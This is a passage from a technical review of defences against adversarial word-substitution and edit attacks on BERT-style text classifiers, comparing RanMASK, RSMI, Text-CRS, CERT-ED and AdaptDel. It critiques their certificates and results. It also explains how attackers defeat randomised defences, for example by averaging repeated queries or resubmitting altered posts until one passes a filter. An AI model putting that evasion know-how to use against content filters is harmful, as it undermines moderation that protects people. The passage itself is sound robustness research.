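| IMDB | DeepWordBug | 48.5% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |

RanMASK's lead is clearest on the long film reviews, where clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 91.5% to about 93%. On AG News, it lowered clean accuracy by about four points with voting and about five with averaged scores. On SST-2, plain RanMASK was no better than FreeLB under TextFooler and worse than augmentation under BERT-Attack.

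The certificates explain little of this. On AG News, successful attacks usually change more words than RanMASK can certify; TextFooler needed to change about nine to fool an undefended BERT. On SST-2 and IMDB, the attacked models masked 30% of the words, and at that rate RanMASK cannot certify any label against even one changed word. The SST-2 certificates come from other models, which masked 70% or 80% of the words and classified only 81% to 83% of unaltered sentences correctly.

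On AG News, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler rose with text length, from 30.4% on items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% on those above 50 words. There was no such trend on SST-2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because longer news items contain more topic words, while longer review sentences do not contain many more sentiment words.

Huang and colleagues used a 90% masking rate on every dataset in their attack experiments. With RanMASK, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 22.1% to 48.5% on AG News and from 8.0% to 53.0% on IMDB, where clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.9%. The true gains may be smaller, because any attack still running after ten minutes was counted as a failure, which favours a slow classifier. In a test of transferred attacks, RanMASK correctly classified 90.8% of the news items that TextFooler had altered to fool the undefended model. Direct attacks reduced accuracy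 far more, as expected if the search is working.

### Counting labels or averaging scores

The two ways of combining the copies can give very different impressions of the same base classifier. Zeng and colleagues compared RanMASK with SAFER on AG News, this time using BERT, which without a defence kept 5.6% accuracy under TextFooler and 16.3% under BERT-Attack:

| Defence | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes | BERT-Attack, averaged scores | BERT-Attack, votes |
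|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 63.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% | 25.6% | 63.0% |

Masking 5% of a news item hides about two words, so the 100 copies are almost identical and nearly always get the same label. An attack program that tries one replacement at a time gets a vote of 100 to 0 before and after, which gives it no information about which word to change. Extreme confidence in a single model obstructs the search in the same way. If the copies' scores are averaged instead, the average moves a little with every replacement, and the search works again.

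When RanMASK took a vote over the masked copies, accuracy under attack fell as the masking rate rose from 5% to 30%, then climbed to its peak at 90%. When it averaged their scores instead, accuracy under attack generally increased with the masking rate and was also highest at 90%.

SAFER had an advantage in this comparison because its votes were even more lopsided than the 5% model's and because, as Zeng and colleagues note, it used the same synonym table as TextFooler. They recommend averaged scores for research on whether a defence works, and votes for a deployed system, where hindering an attacker's search is useful in itself.

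Results for the averaged classifier do not show how robust the voting classifier is, because the two may label the same text differently. An attack that uses only the final label would test the vote directly, as would running the voting classifier on the texts that fooled the averaged one. The certificate applies only to the votes. Its proof would extend to averaged probabilities, because each lies between 0 and 1, but not to averaged class scores, which have no upper limit.

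Averaging sometimes gives higher measured accuracy than voting, as it did on IMDB under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The most reliable evidence for RanMASK is probably the result with averaged scores for the model that masks 90% of words, which raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.6% to 47.3%.

RanMASK needs many passes through the network. Certifying one text takes 6,000, including those used to pick the label, so certifying 1,000 texts takes six million. Levine and Feizi used 11,000 per image. TextFooler needs an average of 357 queries to attack BERT on AG News. Even with only 100 masked copies per query, an attack of that length makes the defender's model classify 35,700 copies of one news item.

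### Letting a language model choose the words

Random masking at a low rate often leaves all of an attacker's changes in place. If an attacker changes two words in a 20-word sentence and the program masks six words at random, both changes remain in 48% of the copies. Masking more words would help, but on SST-2 it lowers accuracy too much.

Zeng and colleagues tried masking suspicious words more often. A masked language model estimates how probable each word is in its context, and improbable words are more likely to be masked because they tend to include misspellings and awkward synonyms. On SST-2, with 30% of the words masked and the label chosen by vote, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%, under BERT-Attack from 11.4% to 22.8%, and under DeepWordBug from 27.5% to 41.7%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. The gain under BERT-Attack is the most surprising, because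 BERT-Attack chooses replacements that suit the context. On AG News, with 90% of the words masked, the choice of which words to mask made no significant difference.

The method has no certificate, because the proof requires the original and altered texts to have the same chance of keeping any given set of positions. When a language model chooses the positions, each replaced word changes the probabilities of the words around it, and therefore which positions the program masks.

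## RSMI: noise in training and masking at inference

RSMI, short for randomized smoothing with masked inference, also masks suspicious words, but it finds them using the classifier's own gradients. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) combines these masks with random noise inside the network, both in training and at inference. It reports two to three times the robustness of earlier defences and proves a theorem about the noise, but the theorem gives no guarantee about changed words and its proof contains errors. It is hard to tell how much of the measured gain comes from the noise interfering with the attack programs.

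### From a text to a label

RSMI adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value that certain layers output. In the usual set-up, these are layers 1, 5 and 9 of the network's twelve, and σ is between 0.2 and 0.4. RSMI draws new noise on each pass, so the same text gets slightly different scores.

To choose the masks, RSMI computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector x_t of each word piece:

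g_t = ∇L(x_t), with saliency score ‖g_t‖

A high score means a small shift in that vector would change the loss a lot. The loss uses the correct label during training and the model's own prediction at inference, when the correct label is unknown.

Training masks the M pieces with the highest scores, where M is between 2 and 4 depending on the model and dataset. It also adds the gradients to the word vectors, which amounts to one step of adversarial training. RSMI then labels a new text as follows:

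1. Mask the M most salient pieces.
2. Classify the masked text five times with fresh noise, and take the commonest label.
3. Return that label if it passes a statistical test.
4. Otherwise, make 50 new copies, each with M masks placed at random among the N most salient pieces. Classify each copy with fresh noise and return the commonest label.

The test in step 3 compares the vote with five coin tosses. In the pseudocode, a label is accepted if its "p-value" exceeds 0.98. This makes sense only if that value is the chance of getting at most the observed number of votes. That chance is 1 for five votes and 0.969 for four, so all five passes have to agree.

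In "The film was dull", RSMI would probably mask "dull", whether or not an attacker had put it there. The model therefore has to learn to classify a text without its most telling words. Attack programs also target these words, so the masks should often land on replacements. They cannot remove every replacement, because TextFooler changes about thirteen words in an average film review and RSMI masks three or four pieces.

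In most of their attack tests, Moon and colleagues average the class scores in step 4 instead of counting votes, so that voting doesn't obstruct the attacker's search. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 77.2% with voting and 56.4% with averaging. They describe no such change to step 2, so the vote there may still hide some information from the attacker.

### A radius in vector space

The theorem divides the network into L blocks and adds noise in each. It states that the predicted label stays the same if the word vectors move by a total Euclidean distance of at most

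R = [1/(2σ₁)] × (1 + σ₂²) × … × (1 + σ_L²) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ₁ is the noise level in the last block, σ₂ to σ_L are the levels in the others, and p_A and p_B are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes.

With a single block, this should agree with the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived for images, but their formula multiplies by σ where this one divides by it. For σ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, theirs gives 0.51 and this one gives 3.2. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius than theirs can be guaranteed from those values, so 3.2 must be wrong. The new formula's radius also grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero. The mistake comes from a lemma that limits how steeply the smoothed prediction can change. The limit should be proportional to 1/σ, but the lemma makes it proportional to σ.

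The factors (1 + σ²) are supposed to show that noise in more layers gives more protection, but they depend on treating a layer's output as if it followed a bell curve as the input varies. If a layer multiplies its input by 3, adding noise leaves the slope of its average output at 3, but the proof would reduce it to 2.59 for σ = 0.4. The proof also averages out the noise within each block, whereas RSMI passes noisy values from layer to layer and combines only the final predictions.

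Even a correct radius would not certify a text against changed words. If four replacements each moved a word's vector by a distance of 1, the text as a whole would move by √4 = 2, well beyond the radius of 0.51. A defender could address this by calculating the largest distance that any permitted replacement can cause, as CISS does, but that again requires a synonym list. Masking is another obstacle because a changed word can alter which other words RSMI hides.

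Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an altered text may lie outside the radius. They describe their validation as empirical and report no certified accuracy. The vote-based proof by Zeng and colleagues does cover changed words directly, once its two errors are corrected.

A separate argument is that masking the most salient token lowers the limit on how fast the prediction can change as the input changes. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because hiding one word can make the model rely more on another.

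### The two- to threefold gain

Moon and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. They used the programs' default settings, without the extra limits of the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

| Model and dataset | No defence | FreeLB | InfoBERT | SAFER | Augmentation | RSMI, no masks at inference | RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
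| BERT, IMDB | 5.9% | 10.5% | 26.4% | 23.8% | 32.0% | 34.9% | 56.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.5% | 17.3% | 7.6% | 31.8% | 28.9% | 47.0% | 73.4% |
| BERT, AG News | 16.8% | 24.4% | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.9% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 23.9% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 49.3% | 61.0% | 66.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 19.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% | – | 34.1% | 49.0% |

RSMI always had the highest accuracy on altered text, but it more than doubled the best rival's accuracy only with RoBERTa on IMDB. On AG News, its accuracy was about 1.2 times that of augmentation. The claimed two- to threefold gain fits the comparison with FreeLB and InfoBERT better. Accuracy on unaltered text changed little, ranging from a 1.2-point fall to a 1.6-point rise.

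The IMDB figures for FreeLB, InfoBERT and RSMI are each the best of three training runs. Reporting the best run favours FreeLB and InfoBERT, whose results varied more. With RoBERTa, RSMI averaged 71.0% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, while FreeLB averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 8.6. RSMI also worked on larger models, raising RoBERTa-large's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB by 66.2 points, to 87.4%.

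The value of masking at inference depended on the attack. For BERT on IMDB, it added 21.5 points under TextFooler but only 1.7 under PWWS. The version without masking at inference was still trained with masks and shifted word vectors, so its results don't isolate the effect of noise.

When Moon and colleagues used masking without noise or repeated sampling, attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time with one mask and 80.7% with five. In another experiment, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the attack success rate from 35.3% to 24.2% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 92.7%. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 74.1% with the full two-stage method, compared with 64% with five copies and no second stage.

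On QNLI, RSMI took 1.9 times as long to train as an ordinary model, compared with 2.8 times for FreeLB. RSMI also took 3.5 times as long as the ordinary model to make predictions, mainly because finding and applying the masks takes extra passes.

### Attacking a model that keeps changing its answer

TextFooler removes one word at a time and ranks the words by how much the confidence drops. Suppose removing a word lowers the true confidence by 0.02, but the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than three times the true drop. TextFooler may therefore replace words that hardly matter and give up, even though a successful change exists.

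An attacker can reduce this noise by averaging the results of repeated queries. Fifty queries for each version of the text would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies the same principle to gradient-based attacks, averaging the gradients over many random draws at each step.

Moon and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simpler model that they trained on randomly masked texts. The next table gives the attack success rate when the model averaged its predictions over different numbers of masked copies:

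| Masks per copy | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

Averaging made the attacks on this model more successful, although it should make a classifier more reliable. The RSMI paper concludes that most of the model's apparent robustness came from obstructing the attack. But it also credits RSMI's two-stage procedure with making it harder for attacks to find the best direction, so part of RSMI's ten-point gain may have the same cause.

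Noise can greatly improve accuracy under attack without retraining. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvFooler, which adds noise at every layer of a trained model purely to mislead attackers. In one news item, it made "Yesterday" look like the most important word instead of "Airlines". On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 11.9% to 49.1%, while its accuracy on clean text fell by 0.24 points.

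Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who averaged repeated queries would get importance scores close to those of the undefended model, but they did not test such an attack. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested one on images and found that averaging 5 or 10 queries weakened randomised defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same, although noise in the network's features still gave some protection. RSMI may keep more of its protection because it trains with its noise and masks, but there appears to be no published test of it against averaged queries.

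Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. An attack program stops at the first wrong label, which may be due to chance. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer makes sense for such a classifier, because it can label the same text correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

Moon and colleagues checked this by classifying 1,000 unaltered texts 1,000 times each, and accuracy barely changed. They then repeated the test with altered texts that had fooled RSMI. On a typical run, the model classified most of them correctly, so many of the recorded failures were partly due to chance. But each attack had stopped at its first success, so the check does not show whether a longer search would have found texts that fool RSMI reliably. It also does not cover searches that failed because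 of noisy measurements.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends treating the average prediction over all random draws as the classifier to attack. That average is fixed, so whether an altered text fools it does not depend on chance. The evaluator has to take enough samples to estimate the average accurately before counting a success. For RSMI, this would mean averaging predictions at every step of the search and continuing when a prediction flips only by chance.

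Occasional failures still matter if an attacker can try again. If an altered post gets past a filter on 10% of attempts, someone who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) therefore advises developers to avoid randomness where possible, and to test any randomised defence both with and without its randomness.

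### RSMI against newer defences

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, re-tested RSMI with BERT under the limits of the 2021 benchmark and averaged five runs. They included FreeLB++, which the RSMI study had left out because of reported problems in reproducing it. They also tested their own method, DiffuseDef, which adds noise to the network's final vectors, removes noise with a small trained network, and averages ten such versions. The DiffuseDef column gives the version built on FreeLB++:

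| Dataset | Attack | No defence | FreeLB++ | RSMI | DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 10.2% | 54.7% | 52.6% | 84.5% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 27.1% | 44.6% | 55.4% | 84.6% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 7.7% | 44.2% | 60.0% | 82.1% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 10.5% | 40.6% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| QNLI | TextFooler | 21.5% | 45.6% | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| QNLI | BERT-Attack | 13.3% | 30.5% | 28.2% | 64.4% |

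RSMI clearly beat FreeLB++ on IMDB, had mixed results on AG News and did worse on QNLI. It also reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 points on IMDB and 3.4 on QNLI, which were larger drops than in the original study.

A result on AG News suggests that RSMI's randomness obstructs attacks. T-PGD uses the model's gradients, so it should generally do more damage than TextFooler, which uses only the model's outputs. FreeLB++ fits this pattern, with 19.6% accuracy under T-PGD and 54.7% under TextFooler. RSMI reverses it, with 79.6% under T-PGD and 52.6% under TextFooler. However, the two attacks also search in different ways, which may explain part of the gap, and on IMDB T-PGD did more damage to RSMI than TextFooler did.

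Li and colleagues list RSMI at 92 billion operations per text, twice as many as ordinary BERT and far fewer than the 459 billion for RanMASK or SAFER with ten copies. That count fits one pass to find the gradients and one to predict. Five predictions would bring it to at least 276 billion, and a text that went to the second stage would take more than 2,500 billion.

DiffuseDef's large lead needs the same scrutiny as RSMI's, because Li and colleagues say that randomness in the hidden vectors makes vulnerable words harder to find. Averaging ten versions of these vectors removes some of that randomness, and it raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 64.2% to 84.5%, the opposite of what happened with random masking. This is a good sign, but only an attack that averages its own queries would test whether the remaining noise still makes vulnerable words harder to find.

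## Certificates for inserted and deleted words

One of TextBugger's tricks was to put a space inside "weak", so that a program that splits text at spaces would turn it into two words, "we" and "ak". RanMASK's certificates do not cover this, however large their radius, because they apply only to texts with the same number of words. Other attack programs add whole words. BAE-I inserts words that a masked language model suggests, and CLARE combines insertions, deletions and replacements.

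### How one insertion shifts the rest

Suppose an attacker changes "The film was dull" to "The whole film was dull". Every word after "whole" moves one place, so the second word changes from "film" to "whole" and the third from "was" to "film".

RanMASK's proof relies on masked copies that both texts can produce. Inserting "whole" leaves no such copies, because every copy of the longer text contains five symbols, even when "whole" is masked, while every copy of the original contains four. In principle, all the votes could therefore change.

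Restoring the length does not help much. If the attacker also removes the last word, the text becomes "The whole film was", which differs from the original in three of four positions after two changes. In a 40-word text, adding a word at the start and removing one at the end can change all 40 positions.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "The film was dull" and "The whole film was slow" are two edits apart, one insertion and one replacement. When the edits are to whole words, an ordinary misspelling counts as one edit, and splitting "weak" with a space counts as two.

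### Separate noise for each operation

*Text-CRS* gives separate certificates for substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It pads or cuts each text to a fixed length and represents it as a set of word vectors and the positions they occupy. The noise and the meaning of the radius depend on the operation:

| Operation | Random noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces words with synonyms, choosing close ones more often | The total rank of the attacker's synonyms |
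| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | The total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffles all positions and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors | Places moved, and the distance between old and new vectors |
| Deletion | Shuffles all positions and blanks each vector with a fixed probability | Places moved, and the number of deleted words |

Unlike SAFER, Text-CRS favours close synonyms, so it replaces "good" with "excellent" more often than with "admirable". Using a word's third-closest synonym adds 3 to the attacker's total. With lists of s synonyms, the radius is at least

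−(s/5) log(1 − p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading classes. For s = 250 and a vote of 99% to 1%, this is 196. An attacker could replace all 50 words of a text with their third-closest synonyms, for a total of 150, without changing the label.

The published results for BERT use 500 texts per dataset and 100,000 random copies of each. These are the certified accuracies at the best of three noise levels:

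| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, clean accuracy | SAFER, substitution | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The paper's table gives no minimum radius, so certified accuracy probably counts any correctly classified text with a radius above zero. That would explain why it is so close to clean accuracy.

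The insertion radius is especially hard to interpret because it is a distance between vectors, not a number of words. According to *Text-CRS*, a radius of 2 lets BERT withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five closest neighbours and 11% of those drawn from its 50 closest. But an inserted word pushes the last entry out of the fixed-length text, and the relevant distance is between the new word and that entry. The entry may be padding or an unrelated word, so these percentages probably overstate the protection.

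The limit on movement is also severe. In a text of 40 positions, a word inserted at the start moves 39 others by one place and takes a place 39 positions from the end, for a total of 78. The formula allows at most 40, so the certificate excludes this insertion. This is consistent with the objection by Huang and colleagues that Text-CRS guarantees nothing under edit distance for texts of more than two words. The limit may be stricter than necessary, because a complete shuffle makes every order equally likely, whatever the original order was, although the distance between vectors would still matter.

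*Text-CRS* also reports an average lead of 64 percentage points over SAFER on texts from five attack programs. This figure counts SAFER's certified accuracy as zero for the four programs that do more than substitute words. With the labels that SAFER returned for those four, the lead is 5.5 points.

### Deleting words at random

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) use a single kind of noise for all edits. For each copy, the program deletes each element of the input independently with probability q and closes the gaps. They developed the method to detect malicious software, where the elements are bytes. In *CERT-ED*, the same group at the University of Melbourne applied it to words and extended it to more than two classes.

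Closing the gaps left by deleted words solves the problem of shifted positions. If the program deletes "was" from "The film was dull", and both "whole" and "was" from "The whole film was dull", it gets "The film dull" both times. The program does not need to insert or replace words, because the proof only requires that deletion produce many of the same copies from both texts.

Suppose first that the attacker replaces r words. A copy of the original loses all r of them with probability q^r, and a copy of the altered text loses all r replacements with the same probability. What remains in each case is a random selection from the same unchanged words, and the base classifier gives identical copies the same label. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − q^r, can vote differently. If p_c(x) is the share of votes for label c on the original text x, and x′ is the altered text, then

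p_c(x′) ≥ p_c(x) − (1 − q^r)

The label holds as long as the right-hand side is above 0.5.

With q = 0.9 and p_c(x) = 0.95, five edits have no effect on 0.9^5 = 59.0% of the copies. The label keeps at least 0.95 − 0.410 = 0.540 of the votes, which is more than half, so the edits cannot change it. With six edits, the bound falls to 0.481 and the certificate fails.

Insertions and deletions need one more step because they change the length. Let the attacker replace s words, insert i and delete d. To contain only words that the two texts share, a copy of the original has to lose s + d words and a copy of the altered text has to lose s + i. Each shared copy is therefore q^(i−d) times as likely under the altered text as under the original, and

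p_c(x′) ≥ q^(i−d) [ p_c(x) − 1 + q^(s+d) ]

For a fixed total of r edits, the guarantee is weakest when all of them are replacements, and the formula then reduces to the earlier one. This agrees with the theorem in RS-Del, which gives the certified radius for two classes as

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − p_c) / log q ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the example above, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is 5.67, which rounds down to 5. Huang and colleagues replace 1.5 − p_c with 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2, which gives the same result for two classes. With more classes, it can give a larger one. If p_A is 0.95 and the runner-up has only 0.01, the radius is six.

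A certificate for only one type of edit can cover more edits. In the same two-class example, the label is safe against six insertions or 21 deletions. Deletions are much easier to certify because the altered text is one of the texts that the random noise could have produced.

The published tables of these radii are easy to misread. They count edits from the neighbouring text back to the text being certified, so the insertion row applies when the neighbour has fewer words. The CERT-ED table labels its columns as the adversary's operations, which is correct only if the adversary has already altered the text being certified. A developer who certifies a clean text and reads the insertion row would claim protection against 21 added words instead of six. The figure of 21 cannot be right, because when seven words are added, at least one of them remains in 52% of the copies.

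### The limit set by the deletion rate

As with RanMASK, even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited number of edits. The limit is three at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%.

In the malware tests, Huang and colleagues deleted 99.5% of the bytes in each copy of a file. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum for that rate, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%. Program files are so long that even 0.5% of their bytes usually contain enough evidence to classify them.

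The same paper shows how to certify one class more strongly than another, which could be useful in moderation. A developer can let a label win with less than half of the votes. If 20% of the votes are enough to label a post harmful, a harmful post with 95% of them is safe against 13 edits at q = 0.9 instead of five. However, this lower threshold causes more false alarms and weakens the certificates for harmless posts. A harmless post with 95% of the votes would be safe against only one edit. For malicious files, this adjustment raised the median radius to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

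### CERT-ED and RanMASK compared

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words and compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five datasets. SpamAssassin contains emails, while LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news articles. Both methods used 1,000 copies to choose a label and 4,000 to certify it. The table gives the results at the deletion or masking rate that the paper highlights for each dataset:

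| Dataset | Average words | Rate | RanMASK, clean accuracy | CERT-ED, clean accuracy | RanMASK, median radius | CERT-ED, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

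Even when the two radii are equal, CERT-ED gives a stronger guarantee than RanMASK, because its certificate covers every set of replacements that RanMASK's does, plus insertions and deletions. In one example, CLARE fooled an unprotected model by inserting two words into a spam email. CERT-ED certified that email's label against three edits, which covers the two insertions.

Like RanMASK's certificates, those of CERT-ED also cover edits that reverse the meaning, which now include inserting "not" before "good".

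In attack tests with both rates at 90%, CERT-ED beat RanMASK on all five datasets against TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. On AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.1%, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK. Surprisingly, CERT-ED did worse than RanMASK on the shorter texts against the programs that insert words. Its accuracy under CLARE on AG News was 67.9%, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK, and its accuracy under BAE-I on IMDB was 71.1%, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK.

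The ten-minute time limit may explain part of this. CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK because deleting words shortens each copy, whereas masking preserves its length. CLARE therefore averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED on AG News and only 4,253 to RanMASK. A test with the same number of queries to each would show whether CERT-ED is really easier to attack by insertion.

### One rate for short and long texts

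A fixed deletion rate suits only some of the texts in a typical dataset. At a 90% rate, a ten-word review loses every word in 35% of its copies. The base classifier gives these empty copies the same label, so any other label can get at most 65% of the votes, enough to certify one edit. A 600-word review keeps about 60 words per copy, probably more than the classifier needs, but its certificate still cannot exceed six edits.

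Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, set the rate according to the number of words n:

ψ(n) = max( p_min, 1 − k/n )

Above a certain text length, each copy keeps about k words on average. The minimum deletion rate p_min prevents short texts from keeping so many words that no edit can be certified. On Yelp restaurant reviews, which average 134 words, p_min is 0.9 and k is 13, so a 134-word review loses about 90% of its words and a 650-word review loses 98%.

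A variable rate makes the proof harder because an attacker who adds or removes a word also changes the deletion rate. Suppose k = 10 and a text grows from 100 to 101 words, which raises the rate from 0.9000 to 0.9010. With a fixed rate of 0.9, every copy that lacks the new word would be 0.90 times as likely as before. With the variable rate, the factor is 0.90 for copies that keep 10 words, 0.81 for those that keep 20 and 1.006 for the empty copy. An insertion can therefore do more damage than it would with a fixed rate if the label depends on the longer copies.

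The proof uses the number of votes the label received but not which copies they came from, so it assumes the worst case, in which they came from the copies whose probability falls most. Finding this worst case is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by value and weight. Here the best order for choosing copies depends only on how many words each copy keeps, so a greedy calculation gives a valid bound. The program also calculates an upper bound for the runner-up.

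Because the rate depends only on length, the program can check each way of dividing r edits among insertions, deletions and replacements instead of every possible altered text. For six edits, there are 28 combinations. It raises r until the lower bound for the winning label no longer exceeds the upper bound for the runner-up.

The printed algorithm returns the first r that fails, although the accompanying text says it returns the previous one. RanMASK's pseudocode has the same mistake. The error does not appear to have affected the experiments. With a minimum rate of 50% on IMDB, clean accuracy was 94.6% and the average radius was 0.34. If the radius had been one edit too large for every correct label, the average would have been at least 0.95.

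### Larger regions, measured in edits

Huang and colleagues tested two versions. AdaptDel uses the formula above. AdaptDel+ sorts texts into groups by length and searches the training data for the number of kept words that gives each group the largest radius, subject to a minimum certified accuracy. They compared both with RanMASK and CERT-ED at a fixed rate of 90%, again using RoBERTa. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the average certified radius, with misclassified texts counted as zero:

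| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five classes | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel's average radius was 14% to 32% larger than CERT-ED's. On Yelp and IMDB, the gains were clearest for the longest quarter of texts. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but much of that gain may come from deleting more words rather than from adapting the rate to each text. At its fixed deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED cannot certify more than six edits, and its averages on these two datasets are close to that limit. A fixed rate of 95%, which allows up to 13 edits, would have been a fairer comparison.

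The paper's main result is that it enlarges the certified region, the number of different texts a certificate covers, by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This measure also allows RanMASK's certificates to be compared with those for edit distance. On SpamAssassin, half of the emails had correct labels and a certified region of at least 10^38.7 texts with CERT-ED, 10^38.8 with AdaptDel and 10^72.7 with AdaptDel+. On LUN, the corresponding sizes were 10^37.7, 10^38.9 and 10^66.9. On IMDB, AdaptDel+ had a smaller median region than CERT-ED, at 10^14.0 texts compared with 10^14.5.

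These numbers are so large because each edit can introduce any of about 50,000 vocabulary entries at any position. In a 230-word email, replacing one word can produce 11.6 million different texts, and each further edit multiplies the total by roughly a million or more. A gain of 34 orders of magnitude on SpamAssassin therefore adds five or six edits, raising the median radius from six words to eleven or twelve. The improvement is useful, but the larger radius still covers only about 5% of the words in an average email.

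AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make it noticeably harder to attack than CERT-ED. In tests on 200 texts per dataset, AdaptDel was 48.5% accurate on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 53.0% for CERT-ED and 10.0% for FreeLB. Under CLARE, FreeLB did best with 73.5%, followed by CERT-ED with 67.5% and AdaptDel with 66.5%. Huang and colleagues describe AdaptDel and CERT-ED as broadly comparable under attack.

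Adapting the rate makes certification faster. Certifying an IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED, 2.9 with AdaptDel and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. AdaptDel+ also needed 8 to 12 hours of calibration per dataset.

### Certificates without sampling

Some edit-distance certificates need no random copies and hold with certainty. One approach limits how much a single edit can change the class scores. If the winning class leads by 3 points and no edit can reduce that lead by more than 0.8, three edits cannot change the label.

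Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher published a method of this kind in 2024 for convolutional networks, but it does not extend to transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues, who have a competing method, say the 2024 method has much lower accuracy and much weaker guarantees than random deletion. They also mention an earlier method that certifies a model against a list of rules for changing strings, which may include insertions and deletions. It works only for LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and only when the list is short.

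## Smoothing large language models by filling in the masks

RanMASK and the deletion-based methods all fine-tune their base classifier on texts with most of the words missing. Many developers cannot do this with a large language model, because companies often give access only through queries, and fine-tuning takes a lot of computation even when the parameters are public. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a way to certify a model without any training.

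A smoothed classifier can be useless if the model hasn't been trained on noisy inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on records of computer network traffic rather than prose. When the models had trained only on clean records, certified accuracy under random noise was no better than guessing in three of four tests. After fine-tuning on noisy records, it was between 68% and 100%.

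### Restoring the text before classifying it

The method of Zhang and colleagues, SelfDenoise, uses the same language model to repair each masked copy and then to classify it:

1. Mask a random share of the words, as in RanMASK.
2. If the share is 60% or less, prompt the model to put a suitable word in place of every mask. If it is higher, delete the masks.
3. Prompt the model to classify the result.
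4. Repeat with new random masks, and return the commonest label.

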